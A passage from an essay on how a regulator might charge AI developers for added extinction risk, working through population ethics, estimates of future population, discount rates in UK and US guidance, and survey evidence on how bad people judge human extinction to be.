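The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) describes a second effect. Removing one danger lowers the total risk and makes society more willing to live with what remains, so deflecting asteroids is worth less if society has already solved climate change. The article reproduces an example with seven possible catastrophes, each of which would be worth preventing if it were the only one, but the best policy prevents only five. It leaves out the most damaging, a climate disaster that would permanently reduce output by 20 percent, because that disaster is relatively unlikely.

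In that example every catastrophe reduces consumption. When Martin and Pindyck later added pandemics that kill people, they found that society would permanently give up more than 10 percent of its consumption to prevent them. Much of that was due to the background threat of economic disasters, and the threat of pandemics also raised what society would pay to prevent those disasters.

These effects arise because the programmes are large compared with the economy. Two developers who each add one chance in a million barely affect each other's charge, so a regulator can bill each $83 billion. If each adds 10 percentage points, the charges can't be calculated separately. In the simplest formula, tripling everyone's consumption would compensate them for either risk alone. But if the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 19 percent, and no increase in consumption would be enough.

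## Counting people who would live later

The charge rate of $83 billion covers only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a further loss. If F is the money value of the lives that would never begin, the extinction loss is

L = N × V + F

Some views set F at zero. Others make it so large that N × V hardly matters.

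### Is it a loss if people never exist?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they harm nobody, because the child never exists. Likewise, on this view, extinction harms the 8.3 billion people it kills but not the descendants they never have, so F is zero. However, if a system released today kills everyone in 30 years, its victims will include children who have not yet been conceived, and they count because they will exist and lose their lives.

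The hardest case for this view is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Suppose a country stores its nuclear waste cheaply, and in 300 years the waste leaks and kills thousands. The policy also affects where people live and whom they marry, so the people alive in 300 years are not the ones who would have existed under a safer policy. The victims have lives worth living until the leak, and they would never have existed without the cheap policy. The policy therefore leaves nobody worse off, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong. A developer whose system shortened lives in the distant future could likewise argue that it had made nobody worse off.

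The total view adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so a happy life counts whenever it occurs. Parfit argued that later people matter by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, killing the last 83 million people accounts for 1 percent of the total loss. Parfit thought it would account for by far the larger part, because their descendants could have lived on Earth for another billion years. Anyone who thinks 1 percent is too little has a reason to make F positive. But the total view also implies that some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and spent much of his career trying to avoid it.

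Critical-level views, which the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, avoid the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a set level from each life's well-being. If the level is 20, a typical life that scores 60 adds 40. A life that scores 5 subtracts 15, so no number of such lives can outweigh 10 billion excellent ones. Awkwardly, these views imply that creating someone whose life is worth living can make the world worse. It can even be better to create a few people in torment than a great many whose lives are mildly good. With a level of 20, F is two-thirds of its size on the total view if future lives score 60, and it is negative if they score less than 20.

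### Pricing lives that have not begun

V comes from the choices of people who trade money against their own risk of death, and people who may never exist make no such choices. In his lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh observes that no market reveals what they would pay for survival. Even a perfect survey could not help, because someone who never exists does not die and so has no loss to pay to avoid.

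Analysts use various substitutes. Jones doubles V for the next generation because a whole life is about twice as long as the average living person's remaining life. Others count years of life and estimate the cost of saving each one. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) takes a total view, counts life-years without discounting in its main case, and ties their money value to world output per person, now about $14,900 a year. If a year of life were worth that much, an 80-year life would be worth about $1.2 million, roughly an eighth of the usual $10 million.

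All these figures come from applying to future lives the price that living people put on their own. For simplicity, the rates below use $10 million for each future life, except where Jones's doubling applies.

### How many people there might be

At $10 million a life, the charge rate is ten dollars times the number of people who count.

The economist Jason Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, made an early estimate of this kind. He supposed that humanity would last another 1.6 million years, about as long as its relative *Homo erectus* managed in all, with a steady population of 10 billion. That makes 16 quadrillion years of life. He then imagined a $20 billion defence against asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century:

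0.0000005 × 16 quadrillion = 8 billion life-years

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50 per life-year

One estimate, which assumes lives of 80 years, puts the number of future people at 200 trillion. Our World in Data reaches a similar number by assuming that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, of which some 200,000 have passed. A population of 11 billion with lives of 88 years would add 100 trillion people over the remaining 800,000 years.

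Larger counts assume that humanity lasts longer or lives in more places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts with a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. *How big is the cosmic endowment* extends the calculation to other stars and assumes that a tenth of them have a planet that could support as many lives. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates an expected total of about 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about settling space.

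| Who counts | Future lives | L as a multiple of N × V | Charge for one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | None | 1 | $83 billion |
| One more generation, at double value (Jones) | 8.3 billion | 3 | $249 billion |
| A typical mammal's lifespan (Our World in Data) | 100 trillion | 12,000 | $1 quadrillion |
| 1.6 million years (Matheny) | 200 trillion | 24,000 | $2 quadrillion |
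| A billion years on Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 1.2 million | $100 quadrillion |
| Space and digital people, pessimistic (Newberry) | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁸ | $10²⁹ |
| Space and digital people (Newberry) | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | $10³¹ |

Using Matheny's figure for the future population, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of 16 years of world output. A developer who added a one-in-24-billion chance would owe $83 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a training run, so the charge would in practice be a ban.

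Most of the people in Newberry's total exist as software. He counts in "human-life-equivalents" so that he can add digital minds and biological people together. Counting digital minds complicates a charge on AI in particular, because an AI system that killed every human might leave behind, or later create, many minds whose lives also count. F would then be smaller than the whole sum. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives any post-human species no weight, which avoids this problem but also excludes most of Newberry's total.

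A regulator who doubts the total view may still arrive at a large charge. If the regulator gives that view 1 percent credence and a person-affecting view 99 percent, and uses Matheny's population figure, the mean charge rate is about $20 trillion. But averaging across moral theories is much more doubtful than averaging across forecasts of the same quantity, because the theories may have no common unit.

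The sums also assume that extinction is the only disaster that permanently reduces the number of people. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this against standard models of population. In the oldest, from Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population, so it grows back after any disaster that leaves survivors. In a leading modern model, family size depends on wages and wealth. If a war kills half of humanity and destroys half of its capital, the survivors are as well off as before and have as many children each, so the population stays at half its former path and half of all future lives are lost. A regulator who counted those lives would have to charge for such disasters too, at up to half the rate for extinction.

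### If the danger continues

Matheny's 1.6 million years and Bostrom's billion are possible only if nothing else kills humanity first. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average, just as rolling a one on a die takes six throws on average. Humanity would last six centuries on average at Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, and a thousand at 0.1 percent. At roughly today's population, each century contains about 10 billion lives, which add $100 billion to the charge rate. The rate, including the people now alive, is therefore about $600 billion at one in six and $100 trillion at 0.1 percent.

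The philosopher David Thorstad draws an unexpected conclusion from this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Let v be the value of one century of human life. Someone who lowers this century's risk by Δp, and leaves later risks as they are, gives humanity that much more chance of getting through the century. Getting through is worth v/r, so the benefit is

Δp × v ÷ r

A given reduction in this century's risk is worth less when r is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the danger is 0.2 percent a century as when it is 20 percent, because at 20 percent the people saved will probably have few descendants. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, whatever the risk was. In this model, greater danger means a shorter expected future, though people who warn of great danger often cite the vast future at stake.

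Thorstad also considers futures that improve. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, a risk r of 20 percent gives a charge rate of $2.5 trillion instead of $500 billion. If it grows with the square of that number, the rate is $22.5 trillion. Both rates would be much higher if r were lower.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) disputes Bostrom's claim that reducing extinction risk by one in 100 million is worth at least 100 million lives. The claim multiplies that reduction by 10¹⁶ future lives, based on a steady population of a billion people for a billion years, as though escaping one danger ensured survival for the whole period. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the extinction risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. The assumption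 of a steady billion people is not cautious either, since demographic models give a real chance that the population will fall well below that.

Accounting for other extinction risks can change estimates substantially. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated that a $250 billion biosecurity programme might save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5, on the most favourable of their three models. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

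This argument reduces only F, not the $83 billion for people now alive, most of whom will die within the century anyway.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that civilisations enter a "time of perils" when they invent powerful technology, and that some survive it. If humanity is in such a period, surviving this century is worth much more than v/r, because a long and safe future may follow.

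How much more depends on how long the danger lasts. In the table, the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period, which includes the present century, and 0.1 percent afterwards. The second column gives the average number of centuries that would be lost if humanity died out in this one.

| Length of the dangerous period | Centuries lost | Charge for one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|
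| 2 centuries | 801 | $80 trillion |
| 10 centuries | 139 | $14 trillion |
| 20 centuries | 19 | $1.9 trillion |
| 50 centuries | 5 | $500 billion |
| For ever | 5 | $500 billion |

Natural hazards do not rule out a later extinction risk of 0.1 percent a century. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from humans' survival for at least 200,000 years that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1 percent a century. But the total risk would fall that low only if people eliminated nearly all the danger they create themselves.

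Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become powerful, and it will become more so. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail. If all countries acted as one, for example, they would take account of everyone the danger threatens. But several countries already contain a twentieth of the world's people, so unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to them, and the pessimists' argument needs risk to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

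Thorstad takes more seriously a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and move workers into safety work until the risk falls towards zero. He mainly objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by giving one body the power to control every other technology.

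Thorstad seems right that the case for a safe future is weak, but a regulator using the mean could ignore such a future only if it were very sure that none was coming. Suppose it gives 10 percent credence to the danger ending after two centuries and 90 percent to the danger never ending. The average loss is then about 85 centuries, and the charge rate is $8.5 trillion, a hundred times the rate for living people. Thorstad's argument is strong against anyone who takes 10¹⁶ or 10³⁰ lives for granted, but it does not justify a rate of only $83 billion for someone who holds the total view.

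### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government should not base its policy on these numbers. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that believed this could pay scientists large salaries to abandon risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and voters would remove it.

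RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports an extreme example from the writer Bryan Walsh. He values 3 quadrillion future people at only $50,000 each and concludes that it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, more than nine times the world's output. Much of the absurdity comes from the implied extinction risk of 5 in a million a year. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in 100 million, which reduces the answer to $1.5 trillion a year. But correcting the probability does not fix the method, because at $10 million a life the answer would still be $300 trillion a year.

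Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count benefits to living people in the usual way, then add whatever those people are willing to pay to benefit people who would live later, which surveys can roughly indicate. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They expect this policy to achieve almost as much safety as a far more expensive one, because the benefits to living people already justify the best measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escaped germ kills everyone, the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

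Their objection is weaker against a charge than against a spending programme, because a spending programme takes money from people who have done nothing dangerous, while a developer can avoid the charge by not adding the risk. Voters who would never pay for bunkers may be quite willing to stop a company from risking their grandchildren's existence, but they would also lose whatever the company would have made. With Matheny's population, the developer of a system that added a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would owe $2 trillion. If the system could cure cancer, millions of living people might die because of the charge, which would avoid eight expected deaths among the living and the loss of 200,000 expected future lives. Even on the total view, the cure could be worth the risk, but the charge would stop a developer who could not collect $2 trillion from patients.

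Unpopularity also does not show that the loss is small. Voters may be unwilling to pay for the safety of foreigners, but that does not reduce the harm to foreigners. The objection therefore limits how much an elected government can collect, but it does not determine L. A government that wants its charge to last could most easily defend N × V plus a modest sum for later generations.

### If survival were bad

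A few philosophers doubt that the future would be worth having. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Richard Pettigrew argues that people who are sufficiently averse to risk should fear a miserable future more than they hope for a good one. Leigh also mentions the worry that wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment, although human survival could then matter because people might one day help them.

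On such views F can be negative, and even a small negative value per future life could outweigh the value of everyone now living. In a future of 1,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, L falls below zero if the average life is worth less than minus $8,300. The charge would then become a subsidy, with the government paying developers to make extinction more likely. A government could refuse to do so without deciding whether these views are right, because the subsidy would endanger living people who have not agreed to die to increase total welfare.

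## How discounting changes the charge

The largest charge rates for later generations come from counting a life in the year 100,000 as much as a life today. Economists rarely add up money in this way. At a discount rate of r, they shrink a later cost or benefit to its present value:

present value = value in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $74 now, and $100 due in 500 years is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. Whether economists should discount future lives at the same rate as money depends on why they discount at all.

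### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for r goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The elasticity μ tells us how much less an extra dollar adds to well-being as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar adds roughly μ percent less. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people are twice as rich after 35 years, and with μ at 1 an extra dollar does each of them half as much good. Even someone who cares equally about every generation therefore has a reason to discount future dollars.

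Until 2026 the UK Treasury set δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent, and added 1 percent for catastrophic risk, which made 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommended lower growth, a higher μ and a deduction of 0.5 percent for rare economic disasters, since savings are worth most to people who have become poor:

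0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They compared this with bond yields and practice in other countries and settled on 2 percent. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need those benefits least.

### When the harm comes later

Suppose a system released today has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone ten years from now. If the population stays at 8.3 billion, the charge without discounting is $83 billion. A discount rate of 3 percent reduces it to $62 billion, or 74 percent of the undiscounted charge, and a rate of 7 percent reduces it to $42 billion, or 51 percent.

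A factor of less than two is small compared with the uncertainty about the probability, on which two experts can differ by a factor of 500. Weitzman (2007) similarly argued in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* that, for climate change, uncertainty about the scale of the damage, combined with a high V, can outweigh discounting.

The choice of discount rate matters little to people who expect the danger within a decade, as Hubinger does, but much more to those whose forecasts run to the end of the century. A loss 30 years away keeps 41 percent of its value at a 3 percent rate and 13 percent at 7 percent. For an extinction in 2100, the charge would be $9.3 billion at 3 percent and about $560 million at 7 percent.

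### How much of the future counts

Discounting also limits how much all later generations can add to the charge. A deposit of $33 that earns 3 percent pays about $1 a year forever, so $1 a year forever is worth about $33 today. In general, at a discount rate of r, a constant yearly value that lasts forever is worth 1/r times that value today.

Before discounting, each future century adds $100 billion to the charge rate, or $1 billion for each year of births. If extinction would come at once, the charge rate becomes:

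| Discount rate | Years of births that count | Added for later people | Charge for one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14 | $14 billion | $97 billion |
| 3% | 33 | $33 billion | $116 billion |
| 2% | 50 | $50 billion | $133 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1.08 trillion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $10 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 0%, if humanity lasts another million years | 1 million | $1 quadrillion | $1 quadrillion |

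At a 3 percent discount rate, a regulator who counts every later generation charges 40 percent more than one who counts none. Valuing a statistical life at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million instead of $10 million raises the charge by about as much. Some 95 percent of the addition from later generations comes from the first century, so the charge is almost the same whether humanity would otherwise last another thousand years or another billion. Thorstad's question of whether the danger will pass also matters little, because a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century only reduces the discounted length of the future from 33 years to 31.

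At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, later people account for more than nine-tenths of the charge, and most of them would live after the first century, so the disputes about population, survival and space settlement all matter again.

### Lives and dollars

The table holds V at $10 million for ever, which is wrong if people get richer. The growth term in the Ramsey rule exists because a dollar does less good to a rich person. For the same reason, a rich person will give up more dollars to stay alive. The two effects cancel. Let c₀ be consumption now and cₜ consumption in year t. With V at roughly u(c) ÷ u′(c), the present value of preventing one death in year t is

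[u′(cₜ) ÷ u′(c₀)] × [u(cₜ) ÷ u′(cₜ)] ÷ (1 + δ)ᵗ = [u(cₜ) ÷ u′(c₀)] ÷ (1 + δ)ᵗ

The first bracket is the fall in what a dollar is worth, and the second is V in year t. This leaves the well-being that the person would lose by dying, discounted only at δ.

The offset depends on how fast V grows. If V starts at $10 million and rises by 2 percent a year, it reaches $18.1 million in 30 years, which is worth $7.5 million today at a 3 percent discount rate. If V stayed at $10 million, the present value would be $4.1 million. HHS expects V to grow more slowly, by about 1.1 percent a year to 2035. Under EPA's middle estimate of income elasticity, 0.40, income growth of 2 percent a year would raise V by 0.8 percent a year.

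Britain's Green Book already allows for this by discounting health at 1.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent, on the grounds that the growth term doesn't apply to health. Freeman and Groom would abolish the special rate and instead raise the money value of health each year before applying the ordinary rate. They accept about 2 percent a year as a default for that increase, but want better evidence on how the value of health changes with income.

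Subtracting 2 percent from their 3 percent leaves a net discount rate of about 1 percent for lives. At that rate, counting later people adds $100 billion to the charge rate, bringing it to $183 billion. If only the UK's 0.5 percent for pure time preference remained, counting them would add $200 billion, for a total of $283 billion. Counting future generations can therefore double or triple the charge even at official rates, but it cannot produce the quadrillions that come from not discounting at all.

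Discounting lives like money would make the charge much too low if AI made people much richer. With consumption growing by 10 percent a year and μ at 1.25, the growth term alone would add 12.5 percentage points to the annual discount rate. A ten-year delay would then cut the charge by more than two-thirds, even though the people at risk would have more to lose than people do now.

### Official rates in 2026

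The White House budget office sets the discount rates for analysing federal regulations in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, it told agencies to use both 3 percent, based on how consumers trade present against future spending, and 7 percent, based on returns to investment. In 2023, the Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

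In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version, in an executive order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The office withdrew the revision in February, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. In April the office's director also reinstated the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal programmes (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

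Britain has moved the other way. In September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, according to a Reuters report on WDEZ. It published its formal response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October (EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026)). According to HM Treasury, the rate under the old schedule fell to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75, and calculations stopped at 125 years.

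| Guidance | First 30 years | Later | $83 billion charge if the harm is ten years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, in force | 3% and 7% | Same | $62 billion and $42 billion |
| US, 2023 revision, withdrawn | 2% | Falls to 1.1% | $68 billion |
| UK, before the cut | 3.5% | 3%, then 2.5% | $59 billion |
| UK review, ordinary projects | 3% | 2.5%, then 2.25% | $62 billion |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5% | 1%, then 0.75% | $72 billion |

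The last column holds V constant. Discount rates are lower for later years partly because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If growth stays low, distant people will be poorer than expected, and benefits to them will be worth more.

Freeman and Groom reserve the social insurance rate for projects that pay off when society is in decline, such as preparing for pandemics. Preventing extinction doesn't fit this category well, because people who escape extinction may be as rich as ever, whereas a stock of vaccines helps people whom an epidemic has made poorer. For effects beyond 125 years, the review calls for replacing standard rates with an explicit analysis of welfare, because small errors in the rate compound into enormous ones. In a passage on the environment, it also advises against standard discounting for irreversible changes such as extinction.

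### Columbus and the case for impatience

In a University of Tasmania lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh argues against discounting lives. He says that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. The arithmetic is right, since 1.05 to the power of 500 is about 39 billion. At 3 percent, Columbus would still be worth 2.6 million living people.

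This objection is convincing against discounting lives at the rate used for money, but weaker against a small δ. Once the rising value of life cancels the growth term, the UK's δ of 0.5 percent would make Columbus worth 12 people today. That still seems hard to justify, because being born in 1451 gave him no greater claim to life than anyone born since.

The best defence of a positive δ concerns what a zero rate would demand of people now alive. If savings earn a return of i for ever, a nation in a standard growth model should save this share of its income:

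s = (i − δ) ÷ (μ × i)

With a return of 4 percent, μ at 1 and δ at 0.1 percent, the share is 97.5 percent. The economist Partha Dasgupta cited this figure to criticize the Stern Review, a climate change report for the British government that used those values of μ and δ. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate, argued that morality cannot require such a sacrifice from any generation, so people are allowed to give their own well-being some extra weight.

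Raising μ to 2 brings the share down to 49 percent without any impatience, so the argument does not establish that δ must be large. A constant δ also describes people's loyalties poorly. Parents may care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone cares more about the twentieth generation of descendants than the twenty-first. Arrow's argument is also about how much people must give up to benefit others, not whether they may harm them. A father who is free to spend his money on his own children is still not allowed to poison other children, and Arrow's argument likewise gives a developer little excuse for endangering people.

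Freeman and Groom report that some accounts of welfare, which treat fairness between generations separately, require δ to be zero, and that others allow a positive δ but there is little good evidence for choosing its value. They kept δ at 0.5 percent.

### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Nicholas Stern, who led the 2006 review, saw no reason to value people less for being born later. He set δ, his discount rate for well-being, at 0.1 percent a year instead of zero only because humanity might die out before they are born. The rate is therefore a yearly probability of extinction. It implies that humanity has about a 9.5 percent chance of dying out within a century and would survive for another 1,000 years on average.

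Using this rate to price extinction risk is circular, because the harm a developer does by making extinction more likely would then depend on how likely extinction already is. If AI developers permanently raised the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the expected future would shrink from 1,000 years to 500. The part of the charge rate that covers later people would fall from $1 trillion to $500 billion, so the next reckless developer would pay a lower rate.

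Part of the problem is that the same extinction risk can be counted twice, once as a harm and again as a reason to discount future harm. Leigh's formula for social welfare avoids this by separating the discount rate for impatience from a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity lasts and 0 afterwards. A regulator can calculate expected welfare with and without the developer's action and charge the developer for the difference.

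It does not remove the incentive, because a future that other people are likely to destroy really is worth less. As with two developers in a race, the regulator can address this by assuming the background risk that would remain if every developer paid the charge.

Freeman and Groom found that the 1 percent for catastrophe in the old British discount rate covered existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If all of it had been extinction risk, humanity would have had a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. They keep the 1 percent but reinterpret it as a premium for projects that pay off mainly in good times. They also lower the rate to account for rare disasters, because survivors would need help more than people do today. Stern's term instead raises the rate, because nobody would be left to help after extinction.

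### Growth and discounting over a million years

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, by Tseng, Chen and Hwang, shows how hard it is to apply ordinary discount rates to very long futures. The paper estimates the benefit of halving all human-caused extinction risk from 2026 to 2125, without discounting, over a horizon of 1.6 million years. For yearly risks between about 0.07 and 1.5 percent, the gain is 35 to 49 years of expected survival, or 296 to 412 billion years of individual life. The paper gives two ranges for the gain's monetary value, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. Only the second is close to the years gained multiplied by annual world output.

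Tseng, Chen and Hwang wanted to test discount rates of 1, 2 and 7 percent, but any rate above 0.0001 percent a year made some benefits negative. Reducing a risk of extinction can't become harmful merely because the future counts for less. The negative values arise because the model assumes that humanity is certain to die out within the 1.6 million years and rescales the probabilities to fit.

Growth caused the opposite problem. The paper describes the totals as infinite when growth exceeds 0.01 percent a year. Even 0.01 percent growth, sustained for 1.6 million years, multiplies income by a number with 70 digits. At the very low rates the model could handle, discounting lowered the benefits and growth raised them.

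A version without the rescaling can use ordinary discount rates. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, halving the risk for a century adds about 49 years to humanity's expected survival, close to the top of the paper's range. Nearly all of those years come after 2125. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 49 years are worth about half of one present year, or roughly $60 trillion of world output instead of $5.7 quadrillion. If the value of a year also grows by 1.9 percent annually, the recent growth rate of world output per person that the paper cites, they are worth about 2.6 present years, or $300 trillion.

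## What people say they would pay to avoid extinction

At official discount rates, counting later generations adds between $14 billion and $200 billion to the charge rate of $83 billion. A regulator could instead set the added amount by asking living people how much humanity's survival matters to them, beyond the survival of everyone now alive.

Discussions usually start with Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Stefan Schubert recounts on an Oxford ethics blog that Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, though Parfit himself thought the opposite.

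Either answer puts a limit on L. If a war that leaves survivors is bad only because of the deaths, killing 99 percent of humanity costs 0.99 × N × V. Killing the survivors too costs the other 0.01 × N × V plus F, the value of the lives that would never begin. Parfit's answer therefore requires

0.01 × N × V + F > 0.99 × N × V

which means that F is more than 0.98 times N × V, and that the charge for one added chance in a million is above $164 billion. Given how many descendants he had in mind, Parfit's own figure would be far higher. The opposite answer allows anything from $83 billion to $164 billion, provided F is not negative. People who think extinction only slightly worse than the 99 percent war belong near the bottom of that range, where L is close to N × V.

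### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction on members of the British and American public. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99 to 80 percent, to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Respondents first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst (83 percent of the British group given the basic wording) then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

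Other groups read a version in which the victims were zebras, or one in which the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third group read the basic wording plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The reminder explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe if some people survived, and go on to have a long future. A fourth group read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

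The researchers repeated the basic and very-good-future versions with Oxford students and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the larger one.

| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing the risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
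| Basic wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think respondents focus on the victims, which would explain why more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. More British respondents also found it uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, but in the American sample that difference could have been chance.

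With 80 percent in place of 99, the step to extinction is the greater only if F exceeds 0.6 × N × V, which makes the charge rate more than $133 billion. This happens to be the rate for a regulator who counts every later generation at a 2 percent discount rate. Under the basic wording, then, about four in five respondents gave an answer that fits a lower charge. With the reminder the British group split evenly, so its median member would be close to $133 billion. (This assumes that badness rises in proportion to deaths, which respondents need not accept.)

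The reminder seems the better guide for a charge. Someone who expects civilisation to end anyway once 80 percent of people are dead will see little more to lose if everyone dies, however much she values the future, and the basic wording does not correct that expectation. The very good future is a weaker guide because respondents were only asked to suppose it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present. The version with the very good future also promised that humanity would recover and stressed that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the quality of the future may not explain the whole increase.

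These percentages all leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently. With them included, the figure for British respondents who were given the reminder falls from 50 to 39 percent. But respondents who scored higher on a test of whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. More careful thought might therefore raise F, though a correlation with test scores is weak evidence for that.

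The American and student samples were replications. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In 2019, 78 percent of Americans had said it would. In the later samples, which also had the option "neither good nor bad", 66 to 69 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Chinese respondents said it would be bad. About 7 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Chinese respondents thought it would be good.

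### Questions about money

Few surveys ask people how much they would pay to avoid human extinction. Economists have studied the extinction of animals much more. The review described in *295 – What is a threatened species worth?* covers 76 papers on the value of threatened species and ecological communities. For humans, most figures labelled willingness to pay are calculated with a formula. Jones used V, not a survey, to calculate his figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1 percent risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* also uses a model rather than a survey. It estimates that people would give up 70 percent or more of their yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. That is about twice the 37.5 percent that Jones's simplest formula gives for a 10 percent risk of death.

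Coleman and colleagues came closest to asking people what they would pay to avoid extinction. In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans, recruited online, what percentage of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 11 percent and the mean was 23.1 percent. Respondents' median estimate of what the world was already spending was 2 percent, and the mean was 7.3 percent.

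At 2026 output, 11 percent is $13.6 trillion a year. To turn it into a value for L, one has to know how much safety the respondents expected to get for the money, and the question did not specify any. The median respondent put the chance of extinction over the next 100 years at 5 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. If the spending removed all of that and was only just worth its cost,

L = $13.6 trillion ÷ 0.0005 = $27 quadrillion

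or about $3.3 million for each person alive. The less the money achieves, the more the same answer implies:

| Share of the yearly risk removed | Implied L | Implied charge for one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $27 quadrillion | $27 billion |
| Half | $54 quadrillion | $54 billion |
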